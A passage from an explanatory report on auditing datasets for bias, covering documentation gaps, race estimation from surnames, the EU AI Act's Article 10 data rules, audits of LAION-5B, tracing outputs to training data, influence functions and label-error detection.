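When the researchers added faults to their datasets, each measure generally rose with the fault it was designed to detect and stayed fairly steady with the others. The exception was COMPAS, where the separation difference barely changed as they switched more labels. The measures become unstable when very few members of a group remain, and they compare only two groups at a time. The paper sets no thresholds for unacceptable bias.

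Even so, the profile can help a developer choose a remedy. Adult has strong proxies for marital status and a high separation difference, and removing the feature most closely related to marital status greatly reduced the disparities. The same remedy made almost no difference in Folktables, which is low on both measures.

### What documentation adds

A datasheet is a document that records facts about a dataset that an auditor can't calculate from the table, such as who chose the labels or why some people are missing. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard set of questions for datasheets, which cover why someone created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what uses are suitable and who maintains it. If the hiring records came with a datasheet stating that the labels were managers' decisions and that nobody had measured job performance,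 a developer from another company would know what to check.

Most datasets come with much less documentation. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets against a list based largely on Gebru's questions. They took 25 datasets each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine repository. Very few pages had more than half of the information on the list.

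| Information | Share of datasets that provide it |
|---|---|
| Tasks people have already used the data for | 95% |
| Number of rows or items | 90% |
| How the creators collected the data | 53% |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labelled the data | 39% |
| When they collected the data | 19% |
| Whether individuals or groups are identifiable* | 15% |
| Whether the people described gave consent* | 5% |
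| Uses to avoid | 2% |

*Only for the 38 datasets about people.

The pages described the data's uses best and its origins worst, although the origins matter more to an auditor. None of the 100 pages included a list of known corrections or an analysis of how the dataset might affect the people in it.

Websites that host datasets can improve documentation by asking for the information. Links to papers or systems that used the data appeared for 92% of the Hugging Face datasets and all of the UC Irvine ones, but for none on the other two sites. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to the fields that each website provides. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) found that 84% of the section titles in 7,433 Hugging Face dataset descriptions matched titles that the site's community recommends, though a section with a recommended title may contain little or nothing useful.

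Rondina and colleagues checked only whether information was present, not whether it was correct. Some of what they found missing may be in research papers about the datasets. They also didn't test whether better documentation leads to fairer models, which would require developers to act on the problems described in a datasheet, such as a biased label.

### Estimating groups that nobody recorded

Most of the audit requires knowing who belongs to each group, and many organisations don't. American lending law, for example, demands fair treatment of racial groups while restricting the collection of information about race. Auditors in the United States often estimate race from names and addresses, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census figures on where people of each race live with figures on how common each surname is among them:

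probability of a race = (its share of the neighbourhood × frequency of the surname within it) / (the same product added up over all races)

Suppose a neighbourhood is 30% black and 70% white, and a surname belongs to 4 in 1,000 black people and 1 in 1,000 white people. A resident with that surname is black with probability (0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1), or 63%.

The formula assumes that, within each race, surnames are unrelated to where people live. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that broad racial categories can break this assumption. The census counts people of Indian, Chinese and Filipino origin as Asian, but these groups tend to have different surnames and live in different places. The census also undercounts minorities and leaves many of their rarer surnames out of its tables. According to *Observing Context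 Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), these gaps tend to produce errors that are strongly correlated with race. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, adjust the estimates using voter records, which show how common each surname is in each place.

Better guesses about individuals' groups don't guarantee a good estimate of the disparity. Suppose the hiring company has deleted its group column, and an auditor knows only that 90% of northern applicants belong to P and 90% of southern ones to Q. A common approach is to count each northerner as 0.9 of a member of P and 0.1 of a member of Q, and the reverse for each southerner. This puts the managers' hiring rates at 56.4% for P and 43.6% for Q, a gap of 12.8 points when the true gap is 20. Assigning everyone to their most likely group gives 58% and 42%, a gap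 of 16 points.

The weighted estimate is too low because it ignores what the outcome reveals about the person. Among northerners the managers hired, 93% belonged to P, and among those they rejected, 86% did, but the auditor counts both as 90%. In general,

error in a group's estimated rate = −(average covariance between the outcome and group membership, among people with the same name and address) / (the group's share of the population)

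For P, the covariance is 0.018 in each region and the group's share is 0.5, so the estimate is 3.6 points below the true 60%. For Q, the estimate is 3.6 points too high. If one group does worse than the other for every combination of name and address, this method always understates the gap. Assigning people to their most likely group can understate or overstate it.

McCartan and colleagues measured the error with voter records from North Carolina, where people state their own race. The true gap between black and white voters in registration as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points, but the most popular method gave an estimate of 24.1. A small gap found this way is therefore weak evidence that the true gap is small.

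The paper's own method, BIRDiE, estimated the gap at 48.5 points. It compares people in the same place whose surnames have different racial mixes. Suppose that in one neighbourhood, 20% of applicants with one surname belong to Q, and managers hired 56% of all applicants with that surname. Among applicants with another surname, 80% belong to Q, and managers hired 44% of the whole group. If the surname itself has no effect on hiring, the only hiring rates that fit both figures are 60% for P and 40% for Q, which gives the true gap of 20 points.

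McCartan and colleagues used BIRDiE on American tax records, which don't include race. They found that black and Hispanic taxpayers were much less likely than white and Asian ones to claim a tax deduction for mortgage interest, and that differences in home ownership alone couldn't explain this. But the method assumes that surnames don't affect the outcome once race, location and other recorded traits are known. A hiring manager who rejects people because of their names breaks that assumption, so BIRDiE is risky for auditing decisions like those in the example.

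### What Article 10 requires

In the European Union, race, ethnic origin and health are among the special categories of personal data that organisations may process only under strict conditions. The EU's AI Act requires developers to check some datasets for bias, so it also specifies when they may use special-category data to do so.

The duty is in Article 10, which covers high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses on a list in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and some systems in regulated products such as medical devices. The amended text, which the Commission publishes as the European Commission's *Article 10*, applies to training, validation and test data. It requires developers to:

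- record design choices, the origin of the data, and how they labelled and cleaned it;
- state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent;
- assess whether they have enough suitable data, and identify gaps that prevent compliance;
- examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs;
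- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

The data must also suit the system's purpose and adequately represent the people the system is meant for. It must be free of errors and gaps, but only "to the best extent possible". The Commission's summary, which isn't legally binding, omits this qualification and states that the data must be free of errors. If a system doesn't involve training a model, the requirements apply only to its test data.

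Several of these duties match steps in the audit. For example, stating what the data are supposed to measure would reveal the difference between being hired and being able to do the job. But Article 10 doesn't specify a measure of bias or a limit on it, so a developer who found a proxy AUC of 0.9 could not tell from the article whether that was acceptable.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, changed who may use sensitive data to address bias. Previously, Article 10(5) allowed developers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The regulation replaces that paragraph with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to those that develop or use other AI systems and models. It doesn't require these additional organisations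 to look for bias.

Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
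- Its records explain why it needed the data.

These conditions protect people's privacy but could make audits harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop a company from giving the data to an independent auditor. Because the data must be deleted, a company that retrains its model may have to collect the information again to repeat the audit. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies had recommended in January 2026 that such processing still be allowed only when strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards.

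The permission to use sensitive data already applies so that developers can prepare, but the duties in Article 10 do not apply yet. The 2026 regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design doesn't change. A private employer could therefore keep using an older hiring model indefinitely without meeting Article 10, as long as the model's design didn't change significantly.

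The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. Developers who follow the EU's official standards are legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Until they finish, developers have to decide for themselves which tests are enough to satisfy Article 10.

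## Auditing collections too large to read, and tracing outputs back to data

The six-step audit works for a table with one row per person. Web collections aren't organised that way, and nobody can read them in full. LAION-5B, the list of web images behind Stable Diffusion, had 5.8 billion entries. Viewing them all at one per second would take about 184 years. Auditors therefore rely on random samples, search tools, counts and automatic classifiers.

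### How large a sample must be

A random sample works well for common flaws. If a share p of the items have a flaw, the chance that a sample of n items contains none of them is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, an auditor needs roughly

n = 3 / p

A random sample needs about 300 items to have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a flaw that affects 1% of a collection, and about 30,000 if the flaw affects one item in 10,000. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 links in LAION-5B to suspected child sexual abuse images, according to LAION (2024), the nonprofit that compiled the collection. That is about one entry in 5.8 million, so a random sample would need about 17 million entries for the same chance of including one.

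By the same formula, an auditor who checks 300 entries and finds nothing wrong can conclude only that the flaw probably affects less than 1% of the collection, which here could still be 58 million entries. Flaws that affect small groups are even harder to find. If a group appears in 1% of captions, an auditor needs a random sample of 3 million to find a flaw that affects one in 10,000 of the group's captions, unless the auditor can pick out those captions first.

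### Counting and searching everything

A search index can find relevant documents in a collection too large to read. It works like the index of a book, listing the documents that contain each word. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (*What's In My Big Data?*, 2023) combined such an index with a program that counts things across a whole collection, and used both on ten collections totalling more than 35 terabytes.

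To find duplicates, the program converts each document into a short code and counts the codes that occur more than once. In the English part of LAION-5B, 1.25 billion of the 2.3 billion captions had at least one exact copy. Duplicates affect what a model learns, because a stereotype that appears 1,000 times counts 1,000 times in the loss. But the most common caption, "Front Cover", appeared about a million times and may belong to many different pictures, so deleting repeated captions could delete pictures that appear only once.

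Elazar and colleagues also searched for personal information, using patterns that match the usual format of a phone number or email address. They checked 100 random matches from each collection by hand. In C4, a collection of web pages, 92 of the 100 phone number matches were real, but in the LAION captions only 7 were. This check reveals false matches, but not the phone numbers that the pattern missed.

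Such audits can improve a collection before anyone trains on it. Dolma's developers used the results to find repetitive junk in the text of their newer collection and errors in their software for removing duplicates. In 2025, *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* described an index for finding problematic content in FineWeb, another large web collection.

To study disparities, auditors count how often a group and a word occur together:

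relative change = (group's share of items with the word / group's share of all items) − 1

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier LAION collection of about 400 million pictures. For 63 words related to crime, they compared each group's share of the pictures with these words in their captions to its share of all pictures. A group that made up 10% of all pictures and 15% of those with crime-related captions would have a share 50% higher. Men's share was 57% higher in the pictures with these words. The share of people who looked Black was 51% higher, and the share who looked Middle Eastern was 206% higher, while the share who looked white was 22% lower.

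These counts show which associations a model could learn, but not the role of each person pictured. A caption that mentions a murder may accompany a picture of the victim, a detective or an actor.

### Classifiers with unequal errors

Captions seldom state a person's race or sex, so Girrbach and colleagues used classifiers to label nearly 200 million people in the pictures. The race classifier was 87.4% accurate on test pictures, but three other models had already agreed on those pictures, so they were probably easier than average. On a separate set of 648 pictures, its agreement with human judges was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two humans agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.65. The labels therefore describe how people look to others, not how they identify themselves. For more than half of the people, the classifier found no clear sign of race.

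A classifier can also help create the pattern an auditor is trying to measure. Girrbach and colleagues noticed that their gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden. If the race classifier similarly relied on the surroundings, treating weapons as a sign that someone was Middle Eastern, it would exaggerate the link between that group and crime.

Text classifiers raise the same concern. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) randomly sampled a total of 16 million captions from LAION-400M and the English part of LAION-5B. A classifier flagged 0.298% of the LAION-400M sample as hateful, targeted or aggressive, and 0.344% of the LAION-5B sample. The samples are too large for chance to explain the difference.

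Birhane and colleagues conclude that scale makes hateful content worse. But for the larger collection, LAION also relaxed its rule for how well a caption must match its picture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The researchers acknowledge this change as another possible explanation. Their margins of error also leave out the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flagged three harmless captions in every 1,000, those errors alone would account for all the hateful content reported in the smaller collection.

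Whatever the cause, each release needs its own audit. An auditor who applied the smaller collection's rate to the larger one would have expected at most 7.1 million flagged captions, but the estimate from the actual sample was at least 7.9 million. They also found that removing pictures an image filter rated as unsafe still left likely hateful text in 0.24% of the remaining captions, because an offensive caption can accompany an innocent picture.

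Birhane and colleagues knew of no research on how well their classifier handles different varieties of English, but they cite evidence that other classifiers wrongly associate African American English with abuse. Suppose an audit covers 100,000 texts in standard English and 100,000 in African American English, with 1,000 hateful texts in each group. The classifier catches 80% of the hateful texts in both groups, but it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless texts in standard English and 3% of those in African American English. The audit would then count 1,790 texts as hateful in standard English and 3,770 in African American English, although both groups contain the same number of hateful texts.

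| Variety | Hateful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 800 | 990 | 1,790 |
| African American English | 800 | 2,970 | 3,770 |

The audit would report more than twice as much hate in African American English, although the true rates are equal. A developer who used the classifier as a filter would also delete three times as many harmless texts in that variety. To detect these errors, auditors need to check random samples of both flagged and unflagged texts by hand, separately for each variety.

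### What happened to LAION-5B

LAION withdrew the collection on 19 December 2023 because of the Stanford findings. Child protection organisations then supplied about 16 million codes that identify known abuse images and links, which let LAION find matches without opening the pictures. It removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead, and released a revised collection in August 2024.

LAION also used an image classifier and a list of keywords to remove about 65 million suspicious entries, and offered a stricter version that removed 176 million. Filtering on this scale can change how often each group appears, so the groups in the revised collection need to be counted again. The revision targeted illegal and explicit pictures, not how captions describe different groups, and it can't change models already trained on the original.

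Other audits examine where data came from and whether anyone permitted its use. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced the sources and licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections that developers use to refine language models. Its public tool lets developers filter the datasets and summarises each one's origins. A follow-up, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), examined websites' terms of service and their instructions to the programs that collect web pages. It found growing restrictions on using web pages to train AI, according to *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), which extends this research to collections of pictures and captions. If websites written by or for one group restrict access more often than others, that group's share of future collections will shrink.

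### Matching an output to its source

An audit describes a whole collection, but a user may want to know why a model gave a particular answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that searches a model's entire training data for exact copies of phrases in its answer. It works with the OLMo models, whose training data are public and contain 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

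The search is fast because the index already lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The program can therefore look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest matches, keeps those made up of the rarest words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

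Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the answer. When GPT-4o rated the documents' relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, the top result averaged only 1.82. Exact matching can also miss a real source when the text has been slightly changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top.

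It is even less useful for explaining decisions. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgments and found that 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in the decision itself. Some of that difference is expected because decisions are usually much shorter than the reasoning. But the same problem would arise in hiring. If a model answers "reject", a search would find many documents containing that word, but they wouldn't explain why the model rejected this applicant.

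### Removing data and retraining

A more direct test is to remove some of the data, train the model again and see what changes. Suppose three managers made the hiring decisions for groups P and Q:

| Manager | Hired from P | Hired from Q |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 of 400 | 200 of 400 |
| B | 150 of 300 | 150 of 300 |
| C | 250 of 300 | 50 of 300 |

Together their decisions produce the usual scores of 0.6 for P and 0.4 for Q. Without manager C's decisions, both scores become 0.5 and the 20-point gap disappears. Without A's decisions the gap grows to 33 points, and without B's it grows to 29. The whole disparity therefore came from C's decisions.

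The answer would be less clear if all three managers had hired 60% of P and 40% of Q. Removing any one of them would then leave the gap at 20 points, although all three contributed to it. Duplicates cause the same problem, because deleting one of 1,000 copies of a text barely changes the model. Researchers therefore have to remove related examples together.

Retraining a model on a hiring table takes little compute, but OLMo's training data contain 3.2 billion documents, and nobody can retrain a large model once for each document. Neural networks also differ from one training run to the next, so even one comparison may require several runs.

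### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example from a model that has already been trained:

change in parameters ≈ (1 / n) × H⁻¹ × g

Here n is the number of training examples, and g measures how the removed example's loss changes as each parameter changes. H is a table that describes how the average loss curves around the trained parameters. If the average loss curves steeply, even a small change in the parameters raises it a lot, so removing one example changes them little.

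For the hiring model, this simplifies to (score − label) / number of applicants in the group. Removing one rejected member of Q should therefore raise the group's score by (0.4 − 0) / 1,000 = 0.0004, and retraining gives almost exactly the same increase.

The estimate is worse for large removals. Manager C rejected 250 members of Q and hired 50, so adding up the individual effects gives 250 × 0.0004 − 50 × 0.0006 = 0.07. The estimated score for Q is 0.47, but retraining gives 0.50. The same calculation gives P a score of 0.53, so the estimated gap is 6 points, while the true gap is zero. Researchers check influence estimates in much the same way, by removing different sets of examples, retraining, and comparing the actual changes with the predicted ones.

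The amount of computation depends mainly on H, which has one entry for every pair of parameters, or a billion billion entries for a model with a billion parameters. Researchers use approximations of H, but they still need to compute g for each training example they want to assess. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions impractical for trillions of tokens, so OLMoTrace matches text instead.

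Methods for measuring the influence of training examples may also measure different things. Some estimate what would happen if developers reshuffled the data and trained again. Others estimate how much each example influenced one particular model, given the order of the examples in its training. The results can differ because examples used late in training tend to have more influence.

### Finding wrong labels

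An auditor can also use a trained model to look for mistakes in its labels. The best-known method is confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt and colleagues published in 2021. It involves four steps:

1. Divide the data into parts, and score each part with a model trained on the others.
2. For each label, calculate the average probability that the model gives it among examples that have that label. This is the label's threshold.
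3. Find examples for which a different label's probability reaches that label's threshold.
4. Treat these as likely errors, and check or remove them.

This works well for scattered mistakes. If someone labels one picture of a cat as a dog, a model trained on thousands of correctly labelled cats will give that picture a high probability of being a cat. But the method assumes that mistakes depend on an example's true label, not on its other features, such as the group a person belongs to.

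The hiring records violate that assumption. Among the people the managers hired, the 600 from P have a 0.6 probability of being hired and the 400 from Q have 0.4, so the threshold for "hired" is 0.52. The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.52 for "rejected". Confident learning therefore flags all 400 rejected members of P, who have a 0.6 probability of being hired, and all 400 hired members of Q, who have a 0.6 probability of rejection, because both probabilities are above the threshold.

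Half of each group could do the job, so Q had 500 capable people. The practical test showed that the managers had hired only 200 of them (40%) and wrongly rejected the other 300. The method flags none of those 300 rejections. If the company "corrected" the flagged labels, the data would show every member of P as hired and every member of Q as rejected. Features that measured ability would make the result less extreme, but the model would still learn a consistent bias as a pattern, and the method could flag fair decisions that departed from it as mistakes.

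### Whether data can predict behaviour

Tracing starts from a finished model, but developers would also like to know before training how a change in the data will affect the result. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (June 2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that fairness researchers still can't predict this. As a test case, they take a developer who wants the share of women an image generator shows in each profession to match American labour statistics. Training on pictures with those shares isn't enough, and they know of no training method that reliably produces the desired result.

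Simpler cases are predictable. The hiring model's scores follow directly from its labels, and under certain conditions Taori and Hashimoto's formula gives an upper limit on how far a feedback loop can drift. Developers can predict a large model's average loss fairly well from its size and computing budget, but they have no comparable formula for its biases.

The strongest evidence against the argument comes from Girrbach and colleagues. For more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor", they calculated the share of women in LAION-400M pictures whose captions used the word, then compared these shares with gender bias in models trained on LAION data. A straight-line fit to the shares accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in bias between categories in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and about 64% in Stable Diffusion. Simple counts can therefore give an auditor a good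 deal of information about which categories will be most skewed.

Those counts are not precise enough for the developer in Biderman and colleagues' example. If the share of women varied between categories with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a formula that explained 64% of the variation would leave typical errors of about 15 points. The researchers also fitted the formula to existing models and did not retrain them on changed pictures, so the results don't show how much adding pictures of female engineers would change the output. The results for race were inconclusive because too few categories appeared with people who weren't white.

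Biderman and colleagues are therefore right that developers can't yet choose data to reach an exact target in a large generative model. Developers can still learn something about a model's likely biases from its data.

Correcting a finished model can't fix a bias that nobody has thought to test for, though some developers doubt that they need such a theory when they can measure a model and correct it. Biderman and colleagues accept that quick fixes are often necessary but point to their limits. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This changed the pictures, which may be good enough for an image of a chief executive, but left the model's associations in place.

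### What developers disclose

Outsiders can audit LAION and trace OLMo's answers because the data are public. Most leading developers don't publish their training data. The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish at least a summary, a separate duty from the rules in Article 10. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain:

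- The amount of data, in broad ranges. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion.
- The names of large public datasets, and a general description of other sources.
- For data the developer collected from the web, the top 10% of website domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer.
- Whether the developer used data from its users or text and images made by other models.
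- Measures to respect copyright reservations and remove illegal content.

The Commission says the summaries may help companies assess how diverse a model's data are. But developers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources, and they have to describe the demographic characteristics of the data as a whole only if that information is readily available, relevant and practicable to provide. A developer could complete the template without revealing how many pictures of engineers show women, and an auditor then couldn't use the summary to make even the rough predictions possible with LAION.

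Few developers had published a summary by January 2026. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and graded all five for clarity and completeness. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss model, scored 93% for transparency, while Microsoft's document scored 33%. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public datasets by stating that it follows the laws on personal information.

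The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. It can now fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duty began.
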